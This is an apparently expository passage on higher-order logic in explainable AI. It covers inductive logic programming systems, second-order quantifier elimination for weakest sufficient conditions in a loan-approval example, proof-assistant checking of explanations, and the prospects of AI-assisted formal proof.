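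Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2021), in *Learning Higher-Order Logic Programs From Failures*, removed the need for metarules. Their system, Hopper, extends the first-order learner Popper, which proposes a program, tests it and uses each failure to rule out other programs. They tested both systems on 22 tasks, allowing 300 seconds per task.

| Task | First-order: literals | First-order: time | Higher-order: literals | Higher-order: time |
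|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a list is sorted | 9 | 65.0 s | 6 | 0.4 s |
| Encrypt a message | 12 | over 300 s | 7 | 1.2 s |
| List the sequences 1; 1, 2; ... up to 1, ..., n | 25 | over 300 s | 9 | 5.0 s |
| Return the last half of a list | 12 | over 300 s | 12 | 155.2 s |

Popper ran out of time on 13 tasks and Hopper solved all 22. However, the researchers had tuned Hopper's limits on rule length and number of variables before recording these times. With Popper's settings and a larger set of background predicates, Hopper still ran out of time on at least 12 tasks. Both programs in the last row have 12 literals, so the number of literals is not the only thing that matters.

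In both of these studies, people supplied the definition of Map, and the reported program lengths do not count it. *Learning Logic Programs by Discovering Higher-Order Abstractions* (Hocquette, Dumančić and Cropper, 2024) describes a system called Stevie that finds such definitions itself. Stevie takes first-order programs that a learner has already produced, replaces some of their predicates with variables, and keeps the general definitions that make the whole collection shorter. For example, a program that capitalises every letter in a list and one that adds 1 to every number have 10 literals each and differ in only one predicate. The general definition also has 10 literals, and each use of it takes 2 more, so the total falls from 20 literals to 14.

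| Programs that work through a list | Literals without the general definition | Literals with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 30 |

A higher-order definition makes a single explanation longer but a collection of similar explanations much shorter. A regulator who reads explanations of fifty models could learn the general pattern once, but a bank that explains only one model gains little from the definition.

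Hocquette and colleagues tested this on 176 programming tasks, holding back a quarter of them. Giving Hopper the definitions that Stevie had found in the other tasks raised its accuracy on the held-back tasks by 27% and cut learning time by 47%. The programs typically shrank from 8 literals to 4. Definitions from these tasks also improved accuracy in five of seven other domains, including chess and drawing with characters. Stevie's running time grows exponentially with the size of its input, and finding the best set of definitions for about 460 literals took 16 minutes.

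Language models can now invent the predicates. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine types of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the models would not recognise the game. Each card became a car, with its suit represented by a shape and its rank by a load number. One useful predicate would be "two different cars carry the same load number". A language model proposes predicates like this, and the logic programming system Prolog runs them on some positive and negative examples. The model receives the results and can revise its proposal. A standard rule learner then searches for the final rule. The percentages below are averages over seven language models, and a trial succeeded only if the learner found the correct rule.

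| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Rule learner alone | 0 of 9 types of hand |
| Language model invents predicates, no checking | 58% |
| Language model criticises its own predicates | 73% |
| Prolog checks the predicates | 80% |
| Prolog checks, but no reuse of predicates from earlier tasks | 67% |

The rule learner alone could learn six of the nine types if every card had a fixed position. The final rules are first-order in every case.

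### Predicate variables with a finite list of values

According to *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* (2025), the predicate variables in metarules range over the predicate symbols that the learner has, possibly including invented ones. They don't range over arbitrary sets, so metarules don't produce the trivial explanation "some property belongs to all approved applicants and no others". With six two-place predicates, the chain metarule has 6³ = 216 instances, so "there are predicates P, Q and R" amounts to a choice among 216 first-order rules. In second-order logic, each of the three variables would have 65,536 possible values on a domain of four applicants.

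The list may even include the predicate that the rules should explain, which allows the rule "x is approved if x is approved". This rule is useless to the learner because a logic program starts without any approvals and adds only those that its rules produce, and this rule applies only to an x that is already approved.

A learner could bring the problem back by inventing a predicate that just lists Ana and Ben. Cropper and colleagues' metarules prevent this because they name no individual objects. Language models are less constrained, and Yu and colleagues found that some of the predicates the models proposed were too specific to generalise. Testing the predicates on further examples helps to reveal such cases.

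Stevie has a different version of the problem. Left to itself, it often replaces every predicate in a rule with a variable, which gives definitions such as

General(a, b, X, Y, Z) if X(a, c) and Y(c, d) and Z(d, b).

This definition fits any rule that links three relations in a row, so it reveals almost nothing about what the original programs have in common. Hocquette and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each predicate variable, which raised accuracy by 8% and cut learning time by 37%.

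Even with a finite list of possible rules, many explanations that look different are equivalent. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (Tiwari, Gray and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cheating that spreads between friends in a class of five. Ten possible rules, such as "if B cheats, then A cheats", can be combined into 1,024 sets, but these sets lead to only 10 different groups of cheaters. In another example, 40 possible rules about families in Florence form about a trillion sets, with only 4,104 different outcomes. Anyone comparing two explanations should therefore compare what they imply before concluding that they disagree.

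An infinite list of first-order sentences can express more than any single sentence can. Jin and Mathur (2026), in *Higher-Order Generation of First-Order Theories*, study finite grammars that generate such lists. Under one of their readings, a structure satisfies the grammar if at least one generated sentence is true in it. For example, a simple grammar can generate "there is a chain of one step from s to t", "there is a chain of two steps from s to t" and so on, which together express that t is reachable from s.

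The grammars become higher-order when their rules take operations as inputs. In Jin and Mathur's example, a rule doubles an operation, so the grammar generates sentences about applying f once, twice, four times, eight times and so on. On ordered finite structures, raising the order of the grammar extends what the logic can express from properties decidable in polynomial time to those decidable in exponential time, then double exponential time, and so on. Every quantifier in the generated sentences still ranges over objects. On unordered structures, these grammars still cannot express that a domain has an even number of objects, because each grammar uses a fixed number of variable names.

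### The weakest condition that guarantees an outcome

Second-order quantifiers can also define an explanation directly. Suppose a bank's rules mention an internal category, "sound", that customers cannot see:

- If x has a steady income and no missed payments, x is sound.
- If x is sound, the bank approves x.
- If y is sound and y is x's guarantor, the bank approves x.

An applicant, a, wants to know what guarantees approval, in terms of incomes, payments and guarantors only. A sufficient condition is one that implies approval, given the rules. The weakest sufficient condition is the one that every other sufficient condition implies, so it covers all the ways of being sure of approval. *Applying Second-Order Quantifier Elimination in Inspecting Gödel's Ontological Proof* (2021) gives the general definition. If T is the conjunction of the bank's rules, the condition is

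∀Sound ∀Approved (T → Approved(a)).

In words, however we choose the set of sound people and the set of approved people, if the choice obeys the rules, then a is approved.

Second-order quantifier elimination looks for a first-order formula with the same meaning. Here we only need to consider the smallest sets that the rules permit, because a belongs to every permitted set of approved people exactly when a belongs to the smallest one. The smallest possible set of sound people consists of those with a steady income and no missed payments. Putting that description in place of "sound" in the other two rules gives the smallest set of approved people, and the condition becomes

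(Steady(a) ∧ ¬Missed(a)) ∨ ∃y (Guarantor(y, a) ∧ Steady(y) ∧ ¬Missed(y)).

In the loan table, this is true of Ana and Ben. If Ben became Dev's guarantor, it would be true of Dev too. The resulting explanation is first-order and no longer mentions the hidden category.

The step that replaces a set variable with a description uses Ackermann's lemma. This step works if one part of the formula requires the set to contain everything that fits the description, and shrinking the set can never make the other parts false. A cruder method for yes/no variables replaces "there is a p" with two copies of the formula, one with p true and one with p false. Eliminating twenty hidden variables this way would produce 1,048,576 copies. *Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary Conditions* (2023) recommends a method based on Ackermann's lemma because the resulting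 formulas are often much shorter.

A small change to the bank's rules makes elimination impossible. Suppose the third rule becomes "if y is sound and y is x's guarantor, then x is sound". Soundness now spreads along chains of guarantees. The weakest sufficient condition is that some chain, possibly of length zero, leads from a person with a steady income and no missed payments to a. This condition is a form of reachability, which no first-order formula can express. The lemma no longer applies because the new rule mentions "sound" in both its condition and its conclusion.

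So no method can succeed on every formula. But according to the survey *Interpolation with Automated First-Order Reasoning* (2025), elimination always succeeds when all the predicates are one-place and there are no functions. That covers rules about the columns of a table, but not rules about guarantors.

When a program cannot eliminate a quantifier, solving a simplified problem may still give a useful answer. The 2021 work on Gödel's argument for the existence of God looked for the weakest assumption about possible worlds that makes one of its theorems provable. The program could not eliminate the quantifier from the original formula, but it succeeded on a simpler one. The resulting assumption was strictly weaker than the one in the existing proof, though whether it is the weakest possible remained unknown.

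Elimination can also show that a second-order explanation is empty. *The Boolean Solution Problem from the Perspective of Predicate Logic* (2017) treats the result of elimination as the weakest condition under which a suitable set exists. For example, a set that contains all the As and only Bs exists exactly when every A is a B. The sentence about a property shared by all approved applicants and no refused ones requires a set that contains all the approved applicants and only approved applicants. Eliminating the set variable turns it into "every approved applicant is approved", which is true whatever the model decides.

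### Checking explanations with a proof assistant

Language models often produce explanations for their answers in ordinary sentences, and a proof assistant can check whether the answer follows from them. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) uses Isabelle/HOL to check explanations from three datasets, e-SNLI, QASC and WorldTree. A language model translates the sentences into formulas and drafts a proof, which Isabelle then runs. If a step fails, Isabelle identifies it, the language model revises the explanation, and the process repeats.

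To see how this might work, suppose the answer is "the bank will refuse Carla" and the explanation is "Carla has missed a payment, and people who miss payments are a risk". The proof fails because nothing connects risk with refusal. Adding "the bank refuses anyone who is a risk" repairs it, and the explanation becomes

Missed(Carla) ∧ ∀x (Missed(x) → Risk(x)) ∧ ∀x (Risk(x) → Refused(x)).

This formula is first-order, even though the program that checks it uses higher-order logic. Many everyday explanations are also first-order, because they apply general statements about people or things to a particular case. An explanation that uses "most" is not first-order, but Isabelle can express it because its logic can quantify over relations that pair people off.

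Higher-order logic is also a convenient common language for other logics. *Discernment is all you need* (Fuenmayor, 2026) traces it to Alonzo Church's simple type theory, which builds everything from individuals, truth values and functions. A predicate such as Missed is a function from individuals to truth values. "For every" is also a function, which takes a predicate and returns "true" if the predicate holds of everything. Fuenmayor argues that this is enough to encode a broad range of logics, including modal logics, which deal with possibility and necessity. A proof assistant for higher-order logic can therefore handle an explanation about what the bank could have done, and no separate program for modal logic is needed.

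A successful check shows that the answer follows from the formulas. The formulas could still be wrong, because the bank might not refuse everyone who is a risk, or the language model might have mistranslated a sentence. The language model may also have reached its answer in some other way, so a valid argument for the answer need not explain why the model gave it.

### Does AI make higher-order proof practical?

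One argument for first-order explanations is that higher-order proofs are too hard to automate. A prover may have to find a suitable set or relation, and infinitely many formulas could define one.

We use induction to prove that the recurrent network correctly tracks whether the number of missed payments is even, for records of every length. Induction quantifies over all sets of whole numbers, so we have to choose the set for this proof. A suitable set contains a number n if, after every record of n months, the hidden state is in the "even" range exactly when the number of missed payments is even. The rest of the proof is a routine check of the network's update rule.

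AI systems have become much better at making such choices. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem quantifies only over whole numbers, but its known proof relies on a large theory of sets and functions. The agents had a human proof from the 1990s to follow, so the result shows that AI agents can write a very long formal proof when a human proof already exists. It is weaker evidence that they could find a new proof about a newly trained model, because nobody has written one for them to follow.

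Eleven days would be far too long to explain one loan decision, but it might be acceptable for proving a theorem about the whole model, such as "an applicant's score never falls when only their income rises", because one proof would cover every future decision. Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding it, so a regulator could verify the bank's proof without repeating the search.

Better proof search helps only when a proof of manageable length exists. Deciding whether an extracted rule holds for every input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. If every true rule of this kind had a proof that was short relative to the network and quick to check, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. So for some networks, a true rule probably has no such proof in any logic, however capable the AI system searching for it.

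Incompleteness also remains, because no program can list all the truths of second-order logic under full semantics, and a team of AI agents is a program. If the agents search for a month and find no proof, the bank still doesn't know whether its claim is false, unprovable in the system they used, or just hard to prove. A counterexample would show that the claim is false, so it makes sense to have some of the agents look for one.
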